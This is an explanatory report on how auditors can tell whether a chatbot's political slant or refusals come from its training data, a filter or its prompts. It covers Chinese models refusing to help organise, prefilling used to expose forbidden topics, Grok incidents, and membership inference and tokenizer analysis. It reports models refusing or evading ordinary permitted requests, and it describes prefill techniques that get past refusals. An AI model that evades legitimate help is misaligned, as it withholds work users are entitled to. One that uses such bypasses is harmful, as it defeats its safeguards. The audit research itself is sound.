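Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted. Half the requests supported a government policy and half opposed it. In each half, some asked for help organising other people and the rest for help writing something alone. Across all the settings, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to write in support of the government and 53.7% of requests to organise others in support of it. For opposition, they refused 41.7% of writing requests and 65.7% of organising requests.

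A model that had only absorbed state propaganda should presumably help with a rally in favour of the government. The refusals look more like the work of Chinese censors. According to earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues, these censors focus on posts that could lead people to gather, and they tolerate a good deal of criticism. This resemblance suggests that the refusals come from an imposed rule rather than an absorbed opinion.

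The evidence for such a rule is weaker than the evidence on countries. Asking for help organising people raised refusals by 8 points even for apolitical community events. The effect was about 19 points larger for political activities, but the difference is not statistically significant once the test allows for there being only four models (p = 0.26). DeepSeek, which had the largest country gap, was no more likely to refuse help with organising than with writing.

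The team then checked whether the models could tell criticism from organising by giving them the same requests in Chinese and asking only for a classification. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo writing requests as not involving mobilisation. Yet DeepSeek had refused, in English, 35.1% of the requests that it labelled this way. Doubao refused to classify in 61 of 72 attempts when the request was to organise political activity in China, but only once in all the other political cases. An inability to draw the distinction is therefore a poor explanation for the refusals, at least in the three models that completed the task.

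Language again provides a clue about the source. If the restriction came mainly from Chinese text, the country gap should be larger in Chinese. It was much smaller, at 18.4 points compared with 62.2 in English. Part of the reason is that the models evaded the request in about 22% of Chinese answers and 2% of English ones, for example by recommending official channels and giving only heavily qualified help. Counting these evasions as failures to help raises the Chinese gap to 32.3 points, still only about half the English one. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary, so this clue deserves limited weight. As with the Qwen image models, though, counting only outright refusals would understate the restriction, and a developer can go further by replacing refusals with steered answers.

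The design shows that a model treats the same activity differently when it takes place in China, but not what caused the difference. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of development produced the pattern. It might come from pretraining data, post-training, explicit safety rules or some combination. Developers may have restricted more than the law requires as a precaution, or training against other harms may have affected how the model handles politics. A researcher needs further evidence to attribute the pattern to the choice of training data.

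### When the model may simply not know

Some apparent refusals are admissions of ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The models answered in up to six languages. Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and labelled 3.3% as refusals.

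The team read some of these answers and found cases where the model had responded that it had no information about the person. In one case, a prompt misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, as "Clara Petei". Mistral's model described the limits of its training data, and the evaluator counted this as a refusal. Such a response is better than an invented biography, so an auditor who treats every one as censorship will wrongly flag models that avoid fabrication.

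Noels and colleagues add that the model could have invented an answer instead of responding "I don't know". If it readily guesses about obscure politicians in general but responds "I don't know" about those from one country, that caution may itself be a restriction. They consider intent often impossible to assess, so they use "censorship" without implying that anyone acted deliberately.

The developer may still be responsible even when the model really has no information about a massacre, because someone could have removed every document about it from the pretraining data. One control is to test the model on equally well-documented events elsewhere. If it has information about those but not about the massacre, the training text probably had a gap. The gap could still have come from the web rather than the developer, because Chinese censors have been deleting such material for decades.

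Noels and colleagues also use the form of a refusal as a clue to its source. They attribute error messages, and canned replies that recur word for word for many different people, to filters around the model. They attribute newly worded refusals to the model's fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages. Canned replies came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and, rarely, from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

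An outsider needs only a list of answers to apply this method, but it has a weakness: a model can memorize a stock sentence. There is evidence of this from models with downloadable weights.

### Finding refused topics without a list

The studies of Chinese models began with a good idea of what the developers might want to hide, but an auditor who suspects a company of protecting some unknown interest has no list of topics to test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build such a list from the model itself. It relies on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. A model that would normally decline to answer will often continue an answer that has already begun.

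Their program works in a loop:

1. Ask the model about a seed term, which at the start is just the phrase "a sensitive topic".
2. Prefill the reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)" and let the model complete the list. Keep up to ten items.
3. Discard items that duplicate earlier ones.
4. For each new item, have the model write six requests about it, then submit these requests normally, without prefilling. Record the item as refused if at least half of the attempts fail.
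5. Choose one of the refused items at random as the next seed term and start again.

The fourth step is essential because a model prefilled to list forbidden topics will produce a list whether or not any topics are forbidden. The program therefore accepts only the topics that the model then refuses under ordinary conditions.

Rager and colleagues tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety data covers 36 topics it should refuse. The method recovered 31 of them within 1,000 prompts according to the abstract, but the detailed results add up to 30. The topics it missed were mostly harmless, such as requests for the model to share a dream. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics recovered 28, so the more elaborate method added little here.

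The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Plain questions did not reveal which politically sensitive topics this model refuses, but the program found refusals on topics including Taiwan, human rights, protests, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama-3.3-70B, from the American company Meta, answered questions in all these categories.

This comparison is more informative than most because DeepSeek made its 70B model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3. The two models share their pretraining, so the political refusals must have come from DeepSeek's later training, not from the pretraining web text. But DeepSeek may not have deliberately chosen them for this model. It trained the model on answers written by its own larger model, and the 70B model could have copied any refusals or evasions in those answers along with the reasoning. Rager and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish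 intentional training from unintentional generalisation, and that doing so would require access to the data.

Prefilling can also test whether a model lacks the information it declines to give. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, DeepSeek's model declined to answer. But when the researchers began its reasoning with "I know that", it described the student-led protests in detail, which showed that the information was in its weights. An auditor using this test should check the answer against reliable sources, since prefilling can also cause a model to invent facts.

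Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, left the reasoning empty in 96% of the refusals they sampled. It also did so in some brief, harmless answers and in longer ones that repeated official Chinese positions, which they take as a sign that the model had memorised those positions. However, using empty reasoning to detect refusals was right only 60% of the time in a balanced sample.

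The method needs an interface that permits prefilling. Anthropic offered one for the Claude model in the study, but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not, so the method cannot be used on many of the most widely used models.

### Separating the weights from the service

With downloadable weights, an auditor can test directly whether a restriction lies in the model or in the service around it. The auditor runs the model locally, without a system prompt, web search or content filter, and asks the questions that the hosted service refused. The auditor should also check the template that comes with the weights, because some templates insert default instructions. If the model still refuses, the provider's filter and hidden prompt cannot be responsible. If the refusals disappear, the service probably caused them, provided it was running the same model.

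Fixed wording in a refusal suggests a filter, but it is weak evidence unless a local test confirms it. In the data of Noels and colleagues, DeepSeek's hosted model responded to a question about Liu Xiaobo with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and a line about being an AI assistant. Rager and colleagues got almost the same words from R1-1776, a model with downloadable weights that the American company Perplexity had made from DeepSeek's.

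R1-1776 also shows why the two versions have to match. Perplexity had fine-tuned it to remove the Chinese censorship, and at full numerical precision it answered the sensitive questions. A compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full version answered. Perplexity's hosted service was running the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Perplexity clearly did not intend these refusals, and no filter produced them, but an auditor who compared the hosted service with the full-precision weights might have blamed a filter for the difference.

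Tests of hosted models often mix the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's filters. Liu and colleagues counted errors from a provider's content review as refusals, so their figures for Qwen may include some answers that a filter blocked. Noels and colleagues found far more refusals from Gemini with its adjustable safety filters at their default settings than with them off. This comes close to a matched control, but the two tests used different versions of Gemini, so some of the difference may come from the models.

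Grok is the best-known example of a chatbot whose odd output came from outside its weights. xAI traced its May 2025 answers about South Africa to an employee's change to the system prompt. In a similar incident that February, according to The Star (2025), someone had instructed the chatbot to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. That instruction was a deliberate political restriction, and it required no change to the training data.

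In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot and said the update was "independent of the underlying language model". The update was active for 16 hours. Such an abrupt start and end fits a changed instruction better than a newly trained model, although a provider can also switch between two models overnight.

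xAI's account removes training data as the trigger, but the data may still have contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made this point in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In Hall's view, the new instructions encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content of the kind found in unfiltered online training text. A model with different training might have reacted differently to the same prompt. To find out, a researcher would run the old and new prompts on the same weights, then the new prompt on other models. Outsiders could not do the first of these because they did not have the weights of the model then behind the chatbot.

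xAI had begun to publish some of its prompts after the May incident. But the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and a published prompt shows what a service was running only if the company keeps it current.

Web search can create a similar confusion. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily mistake the result of a live search for a slant in the training data.

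## Can an auditor prove that particular documents were used?

If an auditor could show that a chatbot's developer had trained it on articles from a propaganda network, the auditor would have evidence beyond the chatbot's answers that training data caused its slant. Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers developed these tests, which they call attacks, to study privacy, since a medical model might reveal whose records it learned from. Copyright owners have since adopted the same methods.

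### From low loss to a likelihood ratio

Training makes the tokens of a document more probable, so the obvious thing to measure is the model's loss on it. For a document of L tokens,

loss = −(1/L) × Σ ln P(token i | the tokens before it).

The loss is low when the model gives each actual next token a high probability. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The simplest attack flags every document whose loss is below a threshold.

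However, some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any model, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even after training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues showed how badly this affects the simple attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 for comparison. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses came from the training set, although these should have been the most likely to come from it. At a threshold strict enough for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified none of the training pictures.

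They therefore proposed judging an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of used items it flags) at a very low false-positive rate. This suits an auditor, who must keep false accusations rare.

Their own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), asks whether the loss is low for this particular item. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with the item and some without it, and records the loss on the item in each. The attacker then fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates

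Λ = p(observed loss | trained with the item) / p(observed loss | trained without it).

Suppose that a document's loss averages 2.9 in models trained with it and 3.1 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.9, the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the loss is 3.0, the ratio is 1 and the test is uninformative. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many of the image classifier's training items as earlier attacks did.

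Most of the work is training each comparison model from scratch. These models should resemble the suspect model in design and training data.

### How well it works on language models

A team led by Google DeepMind trained more than 4,000 comparison models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The models were small, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained on samples of a public web collection. The team summarised each attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the models saw each document once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of comparison models from 128 to 256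 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

Repetition made the attack stronger. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

The team also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently identified as training data for a model with 140 million parameters. LiRA was right about 713 of them and wrong about 287. The model had trained on about 7 million texts, half of the team's pool. If LiRA ranked the whole pool, its true-positive rate at this threshold was 713 in 7 million (about 0.01%) and its false-positive rate was 287 in 7 million (about 0.004%), so the likelihood ratio of a flag was only about 2.5, even for these texts.

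Attacks on fine-tuned models do much better, because fine-tuning uses far less data and the base model provides a comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the positions in a document where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If fine-tuning has still raised the probability of the correct token there, the model has probably seen the document. The method found 14.0% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods. For a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, it found 46.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 15.8%.

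These results correspond to likelihood ratios of about 140 and 47, which would be substantial evidence that a slanted set of post-training examples had been used. But the researchers could count the false positives only because they knew which examples they had used, which an auditor of somebody else's model would not know.

### Tests that recognised the date

Some earlier studies reported much better results on pretrained language models, with an AUC of around 0.8, without training any comparison models. Hayes and colleagues attribute these results to how the earlier researchers built their test sets. For documents that were certainly not in a model's training data, those researchers used texts published after the data's cutoff date, and they compared these with older texts that probably were in it.

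The two groups then differed in more than their use in training. In one such collection, the older texts came from before 2017 and the newer ones from after January 2023. A sentence about a Chinese balloon over North America in February 2023 belongs to the second group, and a program can learn to sort such sentences without using the model. Newer articles may also cover different topics in a slightly different style. A model may predict them less accurately for these reasons, in which case the attack's apparent success is weak evidence that it can recognise training data.

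An auditor can check for this problem by testing whether a simple classifier with no access to the suspect model can tell the two groups apart. If it can, the comparison is unfair. When researchers remove such differences, attacks that don't use comparison models often do barely better than guessing.

One remedy is to choose documents from just before and just after the cutoff. For OpenLLaMA, an open model with data up to February 2023, researchers compared scientific papers posted in the month before the cutoff with those posted in the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But the developer may have collected papers long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the papers in either group was used. The method also can't test older documents, which are more likely to have left a trace in the model because other websites have had time to copy them.

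### A false-positive rate that nobody can measure

Better test sets would not solve the underlying problem, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To accuse a developer of using document x, an auditor has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not used x. Zhang and colleagues define that alternative with a thought experiment. The developer has collected a dataset that includes x and flips a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. If T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the false-positive rate is

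FPR = P(T is in S | the model was trained on the dataset without x).

This is a probability over all the models the developer might have trained without x. Estimating it requires training such models, and the auditor has neither the rest of the dataset nor the developer's training procedure. Even if the auditor had both, retraining a large commercial model many times would be far too expensive.

Running the test on other documents that the model has not seen measures the false-positive rate for those documents, which can differ from the rate for x. Suppose that models trained without x give it a low loss half the time, by chance, but always give other unseen documents a high loss. A test that flags low losses would never flag those other documents, so the auditor would estimate a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for x is 50%.

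Unpublished drafts may be a better control, but they can still mislead an auditor. A newspaper could compare the model's loss on a published article with its loss on earlier versions that nobody outside the office has seen, but published versions are usually more polished. A more serious problem is that people write about a text online once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer trained a model on Wikipedia and deliberately left out the novels, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. An auditor using this test would wrongly conclude that the developer had used the novels.

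The same thing would happen with state media. A government's phrases spread through speeches, reprints and commentary, so a model may predict an official article well without having trained on it.

The argument does not rule out using membership inference in research, where the experimenter controls the data, or to find documents worth investigating further. It may also be weaker for fine-tuning, because an auditor with the base model could feasibly fine-tune comparison models with and without a suspect document. The auditor would still have to guess what else was in the fine-tuning data.

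### Random canaries and the rank test

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as proof: random canaries, watermarked data and word-for-word extraction. A canary is a random string that someone places in a text beforehand so that its later appearance in a model proves that the text was used. The owner of a website could run such a test as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same form and choose one by lot.
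2. Publish the chosen string where a web crawler will collect it but human readers will not notice it, and keep the other 999 private.
3. When the suspect model comes out, measure its loss on all 1,000 strings.
4. Rank the strings from the lowest loss to the highest.

If the published string comes first, the p-value, or the probability of such a result for a model that never saw it, is 1/1,000, or 0.001. In general, if the owner decides in advance to accuse the developer whenever the string is among the first k of N, then

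FPR ≤ k/N.

If a model was never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to fall anywhere in the model's ranking of the 1,000 strings, because the lottery picked it at random. This doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so an auditor doesn't need to know its training data or train a comparison model.

The guarantee holds only if the owner chose the string at random and publishing it does not affect other text that the developer might collect. The owner should also deposit a dated record of all 1,000 candidate strings with someone trustworthy. A meaningless string that nobody quotes meets the second condition, unlike the name of a famous character.

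Canaries have to be in place before the developer collects the data, which limits their use in investigating manipulation. Newspapers can put canaries in their own articles, but an auditor cannot add them to propaganda pages that a developer may already have used. A few suspect pages might happen to contain random identifiers that would serve the same purpose.

The rank test also requires the model's loss on strings the auditor chooses, which few commercial providers make available. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's 20 most probable tokens at each step, which OpenAI's API could supply. The data owner has a secret prompt and a secret response made of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The owner enters the prompt and counts how many of the response's tokens appear in the model's top 20 at the right position.

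If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the developer has not used the data, each random token has a probability of q = 20/50,000 = 0.0004 of being in the top 20. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution. For a response of five tokens, the probability of at least two hits is

P(2 or more) = 1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴ ≈ 10q² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The probability of this happening by chance is about 1.6 in a million. A single hit would be much weaker evidence, since at least one occurs by chance in about one in 500 tests. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the p-value fell below 10⁻⁵⁵. The owner has to know how the suspect model divides text into tokens, and the calculation is valid only if the response was drawn at random.

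### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random signal through a whole text. A program uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and slightly favours green words when it writes or rewrites the text, which readers don't notice. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to favour green words, and the owner can count them in its output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about 9 green tokens by chance contains 28. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

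The owner can calculate this probability because the key was random, like the lottery in the rank test. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected watermarked training data with high confidence when it made up as little as 5% of the training text. That share is small for a fine-tuning set but very large for a pretraining collection. Even state-coordinated media made up well under 5% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues searched. Watermarks therefore seem more promising for detecting training on a particular post-training dataset than on one publisher's web articles.

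### Word-for-word extraction

Extraction needs no preparation, because the auditor simply gets the model to reproduce the text. Intuitively, a model that produces three sentences of a newspaper article exactly must have seen them somewhere. Zhang and colleagues express this intuition as a rough bound,

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible outputs),

which assumes that all the plausible outputs are about equally likely beforehand. Suppose that each token in a 50-token passage could plausibly have been either of two. There would then be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, and an auditor who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the right one by luck. Real text is less tidy than this, but the bound explains why the passage should be long and hard to guess, and why the prompt should not give it away. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7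 8" proves nothing.

In the audit by Waight and colleagues, commercial models completed phrases from state media. These completions fall well short of this standard, because the models had to supply only ten words and many documents contain the same slogans.

Extraction tests can detect more text when they use token probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports tests of Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it reproduced 7.24% of the passages exactly. Counting passages that it would reproduce with a meaningful probability under random sampling raised the figure to 20.91%. Both methods extracted 0.00% of a negative control, which suggests that the matches were not lucky guesses. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues,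 2026) reports that commercial models can also reproduce long stretches of some books, although most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

Even exact reproduction does not identify the copy that the developer used. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly when given the first half. After they deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

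For every remaining completion that the researchers traced, they found near-duplicates that their filter had missed. After the strictest filtering, the completions left were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Extraction is therefore still good evidence that the developer trained on the text or something very close to it. But an auditor can't tell from the output whether the developer collected a propaganda site or a newspaper that had quoted it.

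Auditors who can search the training data may still miss a text that a model learned from altered copies. In the same research, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered copies of a text that shared no long sequences with the original, and the models could then complete the original word for word. A developer could use this method to hide a document from a search for exact matches.

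### Near-duplicates and long lists of suspects

Near-duplicates cause even more trouble for tests that rely on loss. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who shows a judge a list of items that a developer allegedly used, and a test with a very low false-positive rate. The developer responds with similar items that everyone agrees it did not use. If the test flags those as well, it can't prove that the developer used the items on the auditor's list.

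Rezaei and Liu tested membership inference attacks on image classifiers, using pictures from a separate public collection that were most similar to the training pictures. LiRA, one of the attacks, had a false-positive rate (the share of unused pictures wrongly identified as training data) 3 to 103 times higher on these than on ordinary unused pictures. For one classifier, the rate rose from 0.011% to about 1.1%. Another attack's rate rose by a factor of up to 1,842. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can detect groups of similar items that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of those items was in the training data.

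They compare this to forensic tests of firearms. Examiners wrongly matched ammunition to a gun in 0.02% of cases when the right gun was always among the candidates, but in 1.5% of cases when it might be missing. The effect may differ in size between text and images. But news text has many near-duplicates, so an auditor should at least test unused articles by the same outlet on the same events.

When an auditor tests many documents, a low false-positive rate does not guarantee that most of the flagged documents were used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data.

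Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 10,000 articles, and an auditor checks all 10,000 with a test that flags 14% of the used articles and 0.1% of the others. The auditor can expect 14 correct flags and about 10 false ones (0.001 × 9,900), so about 41% of the flags would be wrong. If the developer had used none of the articles, the auditor could still expect about 10 flags, all of them wrong.

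While Zhao and colleagues worked with image classifiers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to text. They compare each suspect document with n documents that the model has certainly not seen:

p = (1 + number of unseen documents with a loss at least as low) / (n + 1).

They then use a standard procedure to keep the false discovery rate below α. It sorts the p-values of all m suspect documents from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k documents. They also adjust the p-values for the estimated share of suspect documents that the developer used, so that the test finds more of the documents that were used.

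Without that adjustment, an auditor with 1,000 suspect documents and a target of 5% would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less to flag a single document. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the auditor would need at least 19,999 documents known to be unseen. If 100 documents all had low p-values, each would need a p-value of only 0.005 or less, and 199 unseen documents could be enough. Showing that a developer used a large part of a collection is therefore much easier than proving the use of one article.

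In a test on Pythia 1.4B, 4.94% of the flagged documents had not been used in training, against a target of 5%. The figure for an earlier method was 13.11%. However, the guarantee holds only if the documents known to be unseen come from the same distribution as the suspect documents that the developer did not use. The test met this condition because it used WikiMIA, where all the unseen texts are recent. In a real audit, the suspect articles would often be old and the known unseen ones new. Old articles might then get low p-values because of their age, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

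### What a document's presence or absence means

Even if an auditor overcomes these difficulties and proves that a developer trained a model on 500 articles from a propaganda network, this is only weak evidence that the developer chose them for their slant, because such articles easily enter ordinary web data. If a developer with a political aim would almost certainly have these articles in its data, and a careless developer would have them 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. It also doesn't show that the articles caused the model's slant.

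Proof of use would be more revealing if the documents were hard to collect by accident. A canary from a private archive shows that someone gave the developer access to the archive or took the data without permission. If each website's copy of an article contained a different canary, an auditor could tell which copy the developer collected. Neither kind of canary would show why the developer wanted the material.

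A developer may also slant a model by removing documents, and membership inference is poorly suited to detecting this because failing to find a document is weak evidence that it was absent. The test that finds 14% of used documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of unused ones leaves 86% of used documents and 99.9% of unused ones unflagged. The likelihood ratio in favour of absence when a document is not flagged is therefore 0.999/0.86, or about 1.16.

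Testing 100 missing articles would help a lot if the results were independent, since 1.16 multiplied by itself 100 times is in the millions. But the results may not be independent, because a single cause may hide all 100 articles. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models whose developers randomly inserted chosen texts into the training data, so they knew exactly what each model was trained on. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the finished model. Increasing the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens also weakened the memory of texts repeated the same number of times in both datasets.

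What an auditor can detect also depends on the test. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, Wikipedia passages inserted into the training data four times had measurably lower losses than unseen ones, but exact completion showed a difference only after 16 repetitions. An auditor who relied on exact completion would have missed the passages inserted four times.

An auditor also cannot tell from a model's knowledge whether particular documents are missing from its training data. A model can learn about a massacre from encyclopedias and later commentary even if the developer removed every report written at the time. And if a report is missing, it may never have been available to the developer.

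Canaries could provide a fairer test if publishers on both sides of a dispute placed them in advance, using similar strings and repeating them equally often. If the strings from pro-government sites then ranked near the top and those from critical sites did not, the developer's data would probably have contained more from the pro-government side. The publishers would also have to give crawlers the same access, since Li and colleagues found that independent outlets had blocked crawlers far more often than state-controlled outlets had.

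## Can the overall mix of the training data be reconstructed?

A developer can slant a model without adding or removing any documents, for example by repeating one group of news sites three times as often as another. Tests for individual documents are poorly suited to detecting this, because an even-handed developer may have used the same articles. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the proportions of the whole mix, using a model's tokenizer, outputs or weights. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes this as the inverse of the usual task, in which a developer knows the mix and wants to improve it.

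### What the order of merges reveals

A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, single letters), counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats these steps, usually tens of thousands of times, to produce an ordered list of merges. Some companies publish this list even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

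Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that each merge shows which pair was most frequent in the text at that step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the text included a lot of computer code.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such facts determine the proportions. Suppose that a developer built a tokenizer from English and Spanish text, that a is the unknown English share, and that only four pairs matter. An auditor counts them in samples of each language:

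| Pair | Per 10,000 letters of English | Per 10,000 letters of Spanish | In the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 | 30a |
| d + e | 5 | 25 | 25 − 20a |
| th + e | 20 | 0 | 20a |
| a + r | 11 | 14 | 14 − 3a |

The third pair exists only after the tokenizer has merged "t" and "h". If the published list begins with "th", "de" and "the", the auditor can reason as follows:

1. "t + h" came before "d + e", so 30a ≥ 25 − 20a, and a is at least 0.5.
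2. "d + e" came before "th + e", so 25 − 20a ≥ 20a, and a is at most 0.625.
3. "th + e" came before "a + r", so 20a ≥ 14 − 3a, and a is at least 0.609.

Three merges are enough to show that English made up between 60.9% and 62.5% of the text. In general, for the pair m that the tokenizer merged at step t and every competing pair p,

Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σ αᵢ × cᵢ(p, t),

where αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ is how often the pair occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. The samples are not the developer's actual text, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues allow violations and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that make the total violation smallest.

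The method was tested on tokenizers built from known data mixes. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English-language data (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. The method works best when categories use different letter combinations, as languages do. Two newspapers that report the same events from opposite sides would presumably be much harder to separate.

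The samples also have to resemble the developer's text. When the team used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

Hayase and colleagues then analysed ten commercial tokenizers. These are six of their estimates, with English making up the rest:

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
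| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 3.7% |
| Gemma | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.3% | 46.6% |

Several estimates agree with what the developers announced. For instance, OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English and presented GPT-4o as more multilingual than earlier models.

### When the tokenizer and the model learned from different text

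A developer builds the tokenizer before training the model and doesn't have to use the same data for both. Meta reported that the first Llama model's training data was 82% web pages and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues analyzed the model's tokenizer and estimated 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books, whose vocabulary is more standard. A developer who wanted to mislead auditors could easily build a tokenizer from a different mix than the training data.

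Developers also reuse tokenizers for years, and a tokenizer's merge list contains no information about data collected after it was built. For example, OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models use GPT-4o's tokenizer with some formatting tokens added, according to their documentation. Other companies keep their tokenizers private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

Single tokens can also point to unusual data, because a long phrase becomes a token only if it is frequent. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label the more than 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain at least three Chinese characters. The experts classified 46.6% of them as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The share was 1.00% for recent Qwen models, 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3 and zero for GPT-4.

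A token's position in the vocabulary also gives a rough idea of how often it occurred, since the tokenizer merges frequent pairs first. Zhang and colleagues measured this relationship on four open datasets and tested it on mC4, a public web collection. They estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they added such pages to an open dataset at this rate, her name appeared at position 181,497 in the resulting tokenizer's vocabulary, close to 185,946 in GPT-4o's. They could not check the estimate against OpenAI's data.

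The model itself may have seen much less of this material. In one test, GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that such "glitch tokens" arise when a phrase is common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's. OpenAI may therefore have removed much of the spam before pretraining. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the phrases were in the pretraining data but missing from later training.

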